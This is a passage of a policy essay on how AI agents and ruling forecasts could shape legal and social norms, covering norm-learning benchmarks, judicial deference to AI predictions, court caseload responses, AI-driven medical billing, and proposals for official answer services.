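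Claude Opus 5 completed the task without a violation in 55.3 percent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 percent, so the main difficulty was discovering the norm. People reached 88 percent, counting only the best human result for each of 25 norms. The models learned mainly from their own violations. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a false belief about the norm even though it saw other agents act against that belief 173 times without a penalty, and it gave up the belief only after breaking the real norm itself.

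Li and colleagues then retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. The test was favourable to the model because it left out every norm the model had found difficult, but it still shows that indiscriminate copying isn't inevitable.

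The models in *NormGym* also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67 percent of trials with queueing norms and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with norms about sharing seats and other resources, by 48 to 30 percent. These success rates don't measure how often the two models made the same mistake, but they suggest that errors would be more varied in a community with agents from several companies than in one with agents from a single company. The setting is simpler than most real communities, since the norms never change and everyone can see each penalty immediately.

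If agents do copy irrelevant habits, those habits could come to look like norms. Imagine a trade of 100 firms where the real norm is to give a supplier a month's notice before leaving. One respected firm happens to send its notices on Fridays. Sixty firms use agents built on the same model, and these agents all copy both the notice period and the day. If the other 40 firms choose weekdays at random, about 68 of every 100 notices will arrive on a Friday. A new manager, or a later model trained on the trade's correspondence, could easily treat Friday as the proper day.

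Choosing Friday becomes a real norm once people or agents start to penalise firms that choose Tuesday. Many human norms are just as arbitrary, and Wynn and colleagues cite work suggesting that such "silly rules" help keep a community's system of enforcement stable. But newcomers have to learn each additional rule, and a person who chose Tuesday for a good reason could lose business over it.

The habit spreads in this example because the agents all copy the same firm. If the 60 agents had copied firms that send notices on different days, spread evenly over the working week, about 20 notices in 100 would arrive on a Friday and nobody would see a pattern.

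### Measuring shared errors on real labels

The best way to find out how alike agents' errors are would be to test agents on rulings that real communities have made. Researchers could give agents from several companies a few thousand recent disputes, such as parking appeals, small claims and contested moderation decisions, all decided after the models' training ended. Each agent would estimate the probability of each possible ruling. Human lawyers or moderators would do the same, because shared errors are a new problem only if agents have more of them than the people they replace.

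The researchers should calculate correlations separately for each dispute outcome to avoid the difficulty with Spiro's measure. Two forecasters who guess at random would then have a correlation of about zero. The researchers should also separately analyze the disputes that divided the human experts, where a shared "error" might be a reasonable reading of an unclear norm.

Parts of such a study already exist. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models from four companies who was at fault in personal conflicts described on Reddit, and presented each conflict in 12 versions. Comparing their answers with the forum's verdicts would show whether the models misjudge the same conflicts. For courts, Stillwell and Harrington found that models predict too many ideological splits, which hints at a shared error.

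The study would also have to vary the agents' instructions, because real agents work for owners with opposing interests. Hossain and colleagues found that two styles of prompt did not affect how correlated errors were on their quality test, but both styles asked for an impartial judgment. An agent acting for a dismissed worker and one acting for the employer would have different goals and know different facts, which might make their errors less alike.

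## Do judges and other officials follow the predictions?

Errors that many agents share would do less harm if judges ruled without seeing any model's forecast, because some rulings would contradict the forecasts and developers could learn from those rulings. If judges consult the same models as the parties, a wrong forecast can lead a judge to rule as predicted, which makes the forecast seem correct. This can happen even if nobody outside the court changes their conduct.

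Even partial deference can have large effects. Suppose judges today think that a certain type of theft deserves 12 months in prison, but a model trained on older judgments forecasts 24. Each judge moves a fraction w of the way from 12 months to the forecast. After each round of sentencing, the developer retrains the model to forecast that round's average. In round n, the average sentence is 12 + 12wⁿ months.

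A model might also have a bias that retraining doesn't remove. If it always forecasts one month more than the sentences it learned from, the average sentence settles at 12 + w/(1 − w) months. The speed limit in the earlier example moved the same way.

| Weight on the forecast, w | Average after five rounds, outdated first forecast | Final average, model biased by one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.25 |
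| 0.5 | 12.4 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 15.9 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19.1 | 21 |

If judges copy the forecast, the outdated sentence of 24 months never changes, and the biased model adds a month every round. Deference can therefore preserve old rules and magnify small biases. The calculation assumes that judges keep their own view of 12 months throughout. New judges who learned the usual sentence from recent judgments might have no separate view that would lead them to move sentences back toward 12 months.

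### What judges use AI for

Few US federal judges say they use AI to inform or make decisions. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a survey to 502 randomly selected federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 38 percent had never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, while 22 percent used one at least weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them. A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

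The true figures could be higher. More than three quarters of the judges didn't reply, and those who rely on AI might have been reluctant to say so. Some didn't know whether their clerks used it. Judges can also get forecasts indirectly, through legal research. A judge who asks a research tool how courts usually treat a contract clause may get much the same answer as a party's agent predicting the ruling, without thinking of it as a prediction.

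A few judges have spoken openly about using AI. In September 2023, Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal described how generative AI had helped with drafting judgments (Avery, 2026). A US federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed it, although the case was decided on other grounds (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

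Private arbitration may change faster than the courts. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, and such platforms are meant to decide cases more quickly and much more cheaply. The association's head, Bridget McCormack, was previously chief justice of Michigan and in that job reviewed complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case (Feiner, *All rise for JudgeGPT*).

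If an AI arbitrator runs on a model that the parties can also use, their agents can run the dispute through that model before anyone files a claim. Their forecast of the ruling would then nearly always be right, unless a human arbitrator reviewed the result and sometimes disagreed. This comes close to Hart's imaginary game in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, because the parties would have little reason to consider any rule apart from what the model does.

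### Systems that show judges the usual ruling

China has gone much further in building AI into judges' work. In 2022 its Supreme People's Court said that AI had a role in every verdict, according to Stephen Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. China Justice Observer (2020) reports that since 2020, judges in certain cases have had to search for earlier ones with similar facts, issues and law, and decide whether to follow them. It adds that two Supreme People's Court judges explained this requirement by saying the public had complained about courts deciding similar cases differently.

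Some systems also compare a judge's decision with earlier ones and flag large differences. The Diplomat (2019) described an early version that automatically warned the judge's superiors, mainly about criminal sentences. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports, based on fieldwork and official documents, that judges must justify these differences to their court's leadership before going ahead. Luo adds that court authorities often decide internally which cases count as similar. That choice can determine the outcome. For example, a theft by a hungry person looks routine when compared with other thefts of the same value, but unusual when compared with other thefts of food.

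These alerts can strengthen the pattern they check for. Suppose judges would depart from the usual sentence in 10 of 100 cases but consider only 2 worth a written justification. The next version of the system then learns from 98 conforming judgments instead of 90, which makes the usual sentence appear to have more support among judges than it does.

China's Supreme People's Court says in official guidance that AI is an aid and doesn't replace judges' discretion, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. But judges in one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that a system for drafting entire judgments offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

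In Shanghai, a system called "206" uses more than 50 variables to recommend sentences. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, found that judges there accepted 75.8 percent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations when the prosecutors had used AI and 65.6 percent when they hadn't. Cases with AI support also took 23 percent less time.

The higher acceptance rate could mean that AI helped prosecutors predict what judges already wanted to do, that judges deferred to a number from a computer, or that prosecutors used the system more often in routine cases. The system also assists judges, so judges and prosecutors might have been looking at the same forecast. Wu and Lin did find deference among prosecutors, who struggled to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

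The forecasts also affect bargaining before a case reaches a judge. Defendants receive leniency for pleading guilty in 87 percent of China's criminal cases. Prosecutors can show a defendant a predicted sentence of, say, three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it, so they can't check the prediction.

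There is little evidence on whether these systems have made Chinese rulings more consistent. Mingyang Chen's *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024) analysed 523 judgments and found no significant link between how similar cases were and how much their sentences differed. But the sample is small, and the study doesn't compare courts with and without the systems. Lou's *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (2025) used a stronger method, comparing changes over time between courts that had adopted AI reforms and courts that hadn't. However, the reforms introduced automatic transcription and trials without clerks, so the results are mainly about efficiency.

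### How models decide cases

If judges follow the models, how the law changes will depend on how the models decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

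*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared human judges with an AI on a dispute where the court had to choose which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, but the AI applied the governing law correctly every time, whether that law was a clear rule or a flexible standard.

Such consistency is useful when the law is clear and fair. But legislators and judges often choose a standard such as "reasonable care" so that later judges can respond to unusual facts. If judges followed models that apply standards as firmly as rules, the standards would become less flexible.

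Models can also be rigid when they forecast rulings instead of making them. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would decide, but still far more rigid than people.

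A forecast with this error has the kind of persistent bias shown in the last column of the table. Judges who gave it some weight would make fewer exceptions, and later models would learn from those rulings. All the models Katz and Zamir tested are now out of date, and newer ones may predict exceptions better.

Posner has suggested that the models behave this way because they learn from the reasons that judges publish and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. The University of Chicago Law School article calls these published reasons the "official story" of law. If judges came to rely on such models, the official story could become more accurate, because sympathy and other unstated motives would influence fewer rulings.

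Language models don't always give consistent answers. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), asked language models five legal questions, each worded 2,000 ways, and found the answers unreliable. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports similar results for 15 models on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes about the ordinary meaning of words. The models' answers varied across nine ways of asking and often didn't match people's judgments.

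Answers can also depend on the date and the choice of model. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that Carissa Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers to questions of legal interpretation were inconsistent over time. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a gap of about 96 percentage points between model families in their advice on the same contract facts. Models from different companies may share many errors, but evidently not all. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) adds that private interests shape the models, so a judge who asks what a word ordinarily means may get an answer that partly reflects a developer's choices.

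The two sets of results are consistent if models are rigid about clear rules but erratic about vague words. Relying on models could then make clear precedent harder to change and the meaning of vague words less stable. A lawyer's phrasing or a software update could decide a case that depends on a vague word. An agent preparing a claim for an AI arbitrator could try thousands of wordings and submit the one that wins. If a court published a ruling that depended on the phrasing or the software version, later judges might follow it as precedent even after the model's answer had changed.

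### A forecast that helps cause a crime

Criminal courts also use forecasts of what a defendant will do. In the United States, sentencing reports often include a score from a tool such as COMPAS, which estimates the risk that the defendant will reoffend. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) argues that these scores can help cause the crimes they predict.

In one hypothetical case, police arrest Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing drugs with intent to distribute. A tool rates him as high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and imposes the maximum sentence of five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who reportedly owes the gang money. The forecast was correct, but with a lower score Terrell might have received probation and never met the gang.

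This can happen in reality only if scores influence sentences and prison makes some people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies of prison's effect that compare similar defendants with different sentences. Their example for the influence of scores is the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. The court that sent him to prison mentioned his high COMPAS score when it ruled out probation. When Loomis objected, the court replied that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score.

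Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that this reply doesn't settle whether the score mattered, because the court didn't say what it would have done if the score had been low. A judge who leans towards prison might choose it without a score, yet hesitate after seeing a low one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later allowed judges to consider such scores as one factor among many.

Checking a tool against past records can hide the problem. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use the example of blue hair, which doesn't affect crime but makes judges more likely to choose prison. For illustration, suppose everyone has a 30 percent chance of reoffending after probation and a 50 percent chance after prison. A tool rates people with blue hair as high-risk, and judges imprison 80 percent of them but only 20 percent of everyone else. Then 46 percent of the people with blue hair reoffend, compared with 34 percent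 of the others, so the records seem to show that the tool works. Comparing only people with the same sentence would show that hair colour makes no difference.

Prison's effect on crime is harder to isolate in real records, because judges imprison people partly for reasons that do predict crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want developers to provide a separate prediction for each possible sentence. If a defendant's risk is 30 percent with probation and 50 percent with prison, the judge can see that prison itself adds to the risk. They know of no tool that does this. They also note that a judge's private hunch could be self-fulfilling in the same way, and would be harder to examine than a score.

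Their argument shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often it happens. A forecast of the ruling itself is more direct, because a judge who follows it makes it come true immediately, without prison having to change anyone's behaviour.

### Separating accuracy from influence

A ruling may match a forecast because the forecast correctly predicted what the judge would have decided anyway, or because the judge followed it. Suppose a tool forecasts 12 months for a certain theft, and judges who see the forecast give 10 months on average. Without the forecast, they might still have given 10, or they might have given 8, in which case seeing it moved them halfway to 12.

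More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the same facts always come with the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved this for any tool whose forecast depends only on the facts it receives. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

X stands for the facts of a case, Ŷ for the forecast and Y for the outcome. The "do" means that someone sets the forecast to ŷ, whatever the tool would have predicted. So M is the average sentence that judges would give in cases with facts x if they saw the forecast ŷ.

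Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations where researchers can detect this effect in records. The simplest is when the forecast has a random element. If the tool randomly shows either 12 or 16 months for the same kind of theft, and the average sentence is 10 months when it shows 12 and 12 months when it shows 16, judges are adding half a month for each extra month forecast.

Rounded forecasts can also help show how closely judges follow the predictions. A tool that rounds to the nearest six months shows 6 months for a case it puts at 8.9 and 12 months for a case it puts at 9.1. The two cases are almost identical, so a two-month jump in the sentences would mean that judges adjust their sentences by about a third of the difference between the displayed forecasts.

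In the last situation, the forecasting model is more complicated than the direct relationship between facts and outcomes. For example, its forecast might rise and fall irregularly as the value of the stolen goods increases, while judges on their own would increase sentences smoothly. If the actual sentences show the same irregular pattern as the forecast, judges must be following the tool.

All three methods require a record of what the tool predicted. Court files contain the ruling, but they might not mention a judge's private question to a chatbot. Without the forecasts, researchers also can't tell how rulings would change under a new tool. If judges move their sentences halfway towards the forecast they see, and the new tool's forecasts typically differ from the old one's by four months, a model trained only on the old facts and sentences will typically be wrong by two months for that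 reason alone.

### A trial with hidden forecasts

A court could run a randomised trial to measure how much forecasts influence its judges. A model would forecast the ruling in every case once the papers were complete, and the court would store all the forecasts but show them only to judges chosen at random. If rulings matched the forecast in 70 percent of cases where it was hidden and 80 percent where it was visible, the 70 percent would be the forecasts' accuracy when judges cannot follow them, and the extra 10 percentage points would be the effect of showing them.

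About 300 cases in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size, and about 1,250 to detect a 5-point difference. The trial would need more cases if a few judges decided most of them, because one judge's cases tend to resemble each other. Assigning forecasts to individual cases would require fewer judges, but a judge who saw forecasts in half of the cases might learn the pattern and apply it to the rest, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

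Rulings that agree more closely with the forecast aren't necessarily better. After seeing the forecast, a judge might recall a relevant precedent or abandon a justified exception. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an initial opinion before consulting AI. If judges in the trial recorded that opinion, researchers could see which rulings the forecast had changed. A panel of other judges could then assess the initial and final decisions without knowing which was which.

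To test whether forecasts influence judges, a court could use two models of similar accuracy and randomly choose which model's forecast to show in each case. If rulings tended to follow the displayed forecast when the models disagreed, that would show the forecasts had an influence. Showing judges deliberately false forecasts would measure the effect more precisely, but it would be hard to justify when someone's liberty is at stake.

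A trial like this would mostly measure the immediate effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a forecast affects only the case it concerns, but a ruling that follows a forecast can become a precedent for judges who never saw it. To measure this later effect, researchers would have to randomly assign whole courts and follow them for years, through several rounds of retraining. Parking appeals and small claims would be a sensible place to start, because there are many of them, their rulings rarely bind other judges, and a mistake does relatively little harm.

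## Can institutions adapt to the volume?

A judge with too many cases has more reason to rely on a forecast, so how institutions handle volume also affects how closely rulings follow predictions. When claims become easier to bring, an institution can charge more for them, limit how many each person brings, punish abuse, sort claims by machine, find more people to decide them, or change the rule that makes them worth bringing. Nearly all the experience so far involves people using chatbots and companies using billing software, not autonomous agents that forecast rulings.

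### Fees and caps

The clearest test of charging more to file claims predates chatbots. In 2013 the British government began charging up to £1,200 to take a case such as unfair dismissal to an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees because they stopped people from enforcing their rights. The judges also noted that the fees hadn't filtered out weak claims, since a smaller share of claims succeeded after 2013 than before.

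A flat fee burdens small claims the most. The table shows the lowest chance of winning at which suing makes money on average, assuming a chatbot has cut the cost of suing to 500.

| Charge | Claim worth 5,000 | Claim worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| Fee of 1,000 | 30% | never |
| Deposit of 1,430, returned to winners | 30% | 79% |

The fee keeps out weak large claims, but it also keeps out every small claim, even those certain to win. A deposit that only losers forfeit has the same effect on large claims but still lets strong small ones through. With a claim worth J and a deposit of D, suing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above (500 + D)/(J + D). The British experience is discouraging for deposits too, because tribunals could order a losing employer to refund the fee, and the number of claims still collapsed. A refund is little help to a dismissed worker who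 can't afford the fee up front.

A cap treats rich and poor claimants more equally. Volunteer moderators decide what is acceptable on arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has put in doubt the practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers. Since October 1, each person may submit at most two papers a month, a measure arXiv calls a stopgap. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time.

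Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month of data is too little to tell. But a cap on papers per person doesn't limit how many people submit. Suppose 34,000 people submit one paper each and 600 people submit ten each. The cap would remove 4,800 papers, but a 15 percent rise in the number of people submitting one paper would add 5,100.

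The cap could still help the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of time. If the cap mainly stops those papers, moderators might have less work even as total submissions grow. The cap also restricts productive researchers who work alone. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can avoid it by taking turns to submit, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it.

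An ombudsman could likewise limit each household to a few complaints a year. That would stop one person's agent from filing hundreds, but it wouldn't stop a million agents from filing one each. It would also prevent a tenant whose landlord had broken the rules ten times in a year from reporting every violation.

### Punishing abuse

Courts have mostly reacted to AI by punishing its most visible mistake, citations of cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting such citations. Judges have been gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases within a year in which New York state judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved people representing themselves, and the judges did not fine them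 heavily.

This leniency is reasonable, since lawyers have a professional duty to check their work and a large fine could ruin someone who trusted a chatbot. But penalties for invented cases do little to reduce the number of filings. A state judge in Washington told Law360 about an apparently chatbot-written document that described the law accurately but cited nothing relevant to the dispute. A filing like this breaks no rule about fake citations, and the judge still has to read it. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, sanctions for mistakes will apply to fewer of the filings that take up judges' time.

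Other penalties target people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing cases. Several states keep lists of these "vexatious litigants". In California, for example, a self-represented person who has lost at least five cases in seven years can end up on the list. A judge can then issue a pre-filing order, which requires the person to get a court's permission before starting another case.

These lists are growing quickly. Law360 reported that by December 2026, California had added more than twice as many people that year as in 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. Florida's additions were up tenfold, but a change in the law the year before had widened the definition.

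Pre-filing orders also take work. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), a federal appeals court required judges to warn the litigant and allow a reply, list the earlier filings, explain why they were frivolous or harassing, and keep the order narrow. That effort is worthwhile to stop one person from filing fifty cases, but the orders can't address a surge of newcomers, such as most of the plaintiffs behind Cohen-Sasson's AI-flagged complaints.

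These lists would be even less suited to autonomous agents. One company's agent could file a weak claim for each of 10,000 owners, none of whom had sued before. To stop this, a court would need to know which agent had drafted each filing and have some power over the agent's developer. California's five-case test also leaves out companies that sue in bulk, because they have lawyers.

arXiv has penalties as well as a cap. Since May 2026 it can ban authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked AI text with errors, such as references to papers that don't exist or leftover remarks from a chatbot. The title of Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, sums up the reception. Some suspended authors must first submit work that has passed peer review, and CERN Courier reports that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. This makes the return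 to normal depend on journals, whose reviewers also have limited time.

### Sorting by machine and adding judges

If AI reduces the work of writing claims, it might also reduce the work of reading them. arXiv already uses a tool that flags doubtful papers, but this saves no work if a person then has to examine them. CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held back by the tool or a moderator has grown even faster than rejections, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteers.

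Letting the machine reject claims by itself would save more time but shut out more people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims are hopeless, and the machine rejects 90 percent of the hopeless claims but also 10 percent of the others. It would reject 1,800 claims, half of which deserve a hearing. It would probably make this mistake most often with new kinds of claim, such as Emily B.'s.

US courts have been more cautious. Law360 reports that judges and staff in several places have begun trying AI on debt-collection cases and some tedious tasks, but don't consider it a substitute for human judgment. Debt collection is a sensible place to try it, because companies file these cases in bulk and many defendants never respond. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend found that some of the claims have flaws that nobody points out. AI could check whether the documents show that the company owns the debt,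 which would protect defendants instead of turning claimants away.

Wilf-Townsend also suggests that agencies examine a random selection of such claims. If a company files 10,000 claims and 5 percent are defective, checking 100 of them gives a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one defect. To deter the company, though, the penalty must be heavy. If the court checks one claim in a hundred, filing defective claims remains profitable unless the penalty for each one found is more than a hundred times what such a claim earns.

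Adding judges is the most direct response and the slowest. New federal judgeships require an act of Congress, and the parties disagree about which president should fill them. In December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill that would have created 66 judgeships over about a decade. According to Law360, several of the districts with the largest increases in self-represented cases, including Delaware, Idaho and Nebraska, are among the courts most in need of judges. Adding judges would not restrict anyone's access to the courts, but shorter waiting times could attract more cases, as Vermont's fast court did.

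### AI on both sides of a hospital bill

Medical billing in the United States is the best current example of opposing parties both using AI to influence a classification. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, assigns each hospital stay to one of three levels of severity and pays more for the higher ones. A secondary diagnosis can move a patient up a level even if the treatment stays the same. Hospitals therefore use software that searches test results and doctors' notes for signs of conditions nobody wrote down, such as anaemia after an operation. Insurers use AI to look for bills they can reduce or refuse.

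The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated in September 2026 that more intensive coding had cost its members' health plans an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar* (2026) reports that anaemia diagnoses were 38 percent more common in hospitals where coding had grown most than in similar hospitals. But only 16.9 percent of the diagnosed patients received a transfusion, compared with 19.3 percent elsewhere. The insurers conclude from these figures that the patients weren't sicker.

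The figures don't fully support that conclusion. If both comparisons involve the same hospitals, patients who had both the diagnosis and a transfusion were still about 21 percent more common where coding had grown most (1.38 × 16.9/19.3). Those hospitals may have both treated somewhat sicker patients and labelled more mild cases. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from AHA, the hospitals' own association, attributes higher coding to an ageing population and to simpler treatments moving out of hospitals. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift to higher billing codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024, and considers fuller documentation the likely reason.

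A correct diagnosis can also cost more than the people who wrote the payment rule intended. When doctors recorded mild anaemia only if it mattered, the label was a fair sign of a difficult case. Once software records it every time, the label is a weaker sign, though each one may be accurate.

Insurers have responded by cutting payments automatically. The hospitals' association complains that some insurers do this without reading the medical records, and that they often reverse the cuts after a costly appeal. The cuts are hardest on hospitals that can't afford to appeal, and patients can face delayed treatment or unpaid bills.

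Cuts to every hospital's payments also push more hospitals to adopt the software. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 similar patients, and an insurer pays 20,000 for a complex case and 10,000 for a simple one. The first hospital labels 20 patients complex and earns 1.2 million. The second uses AI, labels 30 complex and earns 1.3 million. To recover the extra 100,000, the insurer cuts the payment for every complex case to 18,000. The hospital with AI still earns 1.24 million, but the one without it drops from 1.2 million to 1.16 million.

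The Peterson Health Technology Institute brought hospitals, insurers and developers together in January 2026 to discuss AI tools. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports that participants were concerned about prior authorization, where a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treatment. AI lets doctors send fuller requests with less effort and lets insurers process more of them at a lower cost per decision. Participants feared that this would increase activity without making the system more efficient.

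### Changing the rule

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) treats billing as one of the two areas where AI use is growing fastest, and its summary calls payment policy the strongest way to cut costs across the system. PHTI adds that the effect of the insurers' cuts is not yet known. Billing software companies also blame the payment system rather than AI, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). If insurers paid for treatment instead of diagnoses, hospitals would earn nothing extra when software found untreated anaemia. But they would then have a reason to give more transfusions, so the new rule would need monitoring too.

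arXiv made a smaller change of this kind. It now accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only if they have already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that such papers were never officially among the accepted types, but moderators used to admit them at their discretion. The change replaces a judgment about quality with a fact that is easy to check. It shuts out good reviews by people who can't wait for a journal, or whose subject no journal covers.

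*Law's Cost Disease*, by Abramowicz, offers the most developed proposal for the courts. Some US procedural rules already require judges to consider cost. For example, judges can refuse a request for documents if meeting it would be unreasonably expensive. If AI makes searching documents cheap, judges can allow broader requests without waiting for a new law. Abramowicz calls such rules "automatic stabilizers", after the taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves in a recession.

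Other doctrines depend on cost, though courts don't say so. In 2007 and 2009 the Supreme Court made it easier to dismiss complaints at the start of a case, and many commentators think the justices wanted to reduce frivolous lawsuits. But the opinions don't attribute the change to rising costs, so later judges have no clear reason to relax the test if costs fall. Abramowicz wants judges to say when expense is the reason for a doctrine. More cases could then go to trial once trials became affordable, and lawmakers could replace some rigid rules with flexible standards.

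Easier enforcement can also make a rule harsher than lawmakers intended. Legislatures may threaten long prison sentences partly because they expect busy prosecutors to offer shorter ones in return for guilty pleas. If AI lets prosecutors try more cases, they have less need to bargain, and sentences could rise without any change in the law. Similarly, copyright holders have the right to sue over many minor violations that nobody has found worth pursuing. Abramowicz suggests that legislators or judges might narrow such rights if agents began to enforce all of them.

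This proposal's weak point is that AI might reduce the parties' costs much faster than the court's workload. A judge who allows more evidence because it has become cheap to produce still has to read it. Doctrines that weigh "cost" would therefore need to count the judge's time separately. Flexible standards would also leave more disputes for judges to decide, and they drift more easily than clear rules.

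The simplest changes might be outside the courtroom. For example, faster decisions by the immigration agency would have removed most of the Vermont applicants' reason to sue.

### Banning the forecast

A French justice reform law of March 2019 bans anyone from reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A few years earlier, the lawyer Michaël Benesty had published statistics showing large differences in how judges ruled on appeals against expulsion orders. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, also in March 2019. It accepted that profiling judges could lead to pressure on them and to strategic choices of court, which could distort how the justice system works.

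Little is known about whether the ban has had that benefit. The ban covers only named individuals, so companies can still forecast rulings by court and type of dispute, and French firms have continued to sell such forecasts. It may reduce accuracy only slightly in the civil cases that are hardest to predict, where details about the judge didn't improve Lera and colleagues' forecasts. A similar ban would reduce accuracy more at the US Supreme Court, where models rely heavily on how each justice usually votes.

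The ban also blocks researchers and litigants who want to show that a judge is biased. Experienced local lawyers already know the judges' habits, so they keep an advantage that public statistics might have reduced. Less forecasting might not reduce the number of cases, because accurate forecasts also deter weak claims.

### Official answers at machine speed

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell would instead give agents better access to a community's judgments. They argue that agents that constantly choose suppliers, prices and staff need authoritative answers before they act, and that existing institutions are too slow to provide them. Some answers would be simple facts. For instance, an agent could query a state-run service to check whether there is a valid court order against a supplier.

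One proposal for harder questions is to create "model specification institutions". Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards and label examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Developers could train agents on these examples, and agents could also send in questions while they work. An unclear question would go either to a human jury or to a model that predicts what the jury would say and is regularly checked against real juries. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who takes part. A retailers' association could set up a voluntary version, for example to stop its members' agents from dropping suppliers under political pressure.

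This could relieve courts considerably. If the retailer's agent and the supplier's agent get the same official answer before the contract ends, the two companies have much less to dispute. But it could also prevent the contested cases that improve the answers. The proposal's regular checks are meant to keep the model close to what people think, and whether they do depends heavily on which questions reach a jury.

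Suppose agents send a million questions a year and the model answers nearly all of them. If juries get only the questions where the model's confidence is low, they never see the ones where its confidence is high but its answer is out of date. If juries instead get 1,000 questions chosen at random, a type of conduct that makes up 2 percent of the questions will get about 20 jury decisions a year. If juries used to approve of that conduct 90 percent of the time and now approve 40 percent of the time, the model will predict 18 approvals and juries will give about 8, a difference too large to be chance. But a type of conduct that makes up one question in 100,000 would reach a jury about once a century. The institution would have to set aside some jury cases for rare and new questions, and someone would have to recognise the new ones.

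A question also contains less information than a lawsuit. When a retailer's agent asks whether it may drop a supplier, the supplier isn't there to object. Nobody has yet suffered the consequences, so there may be no evidence of how bad they would be. In the earlier factory example, an institution could say at once whether 70 hours a week was acceptable, but it would be guessing about the harm to neighbours until a factory had run that long.

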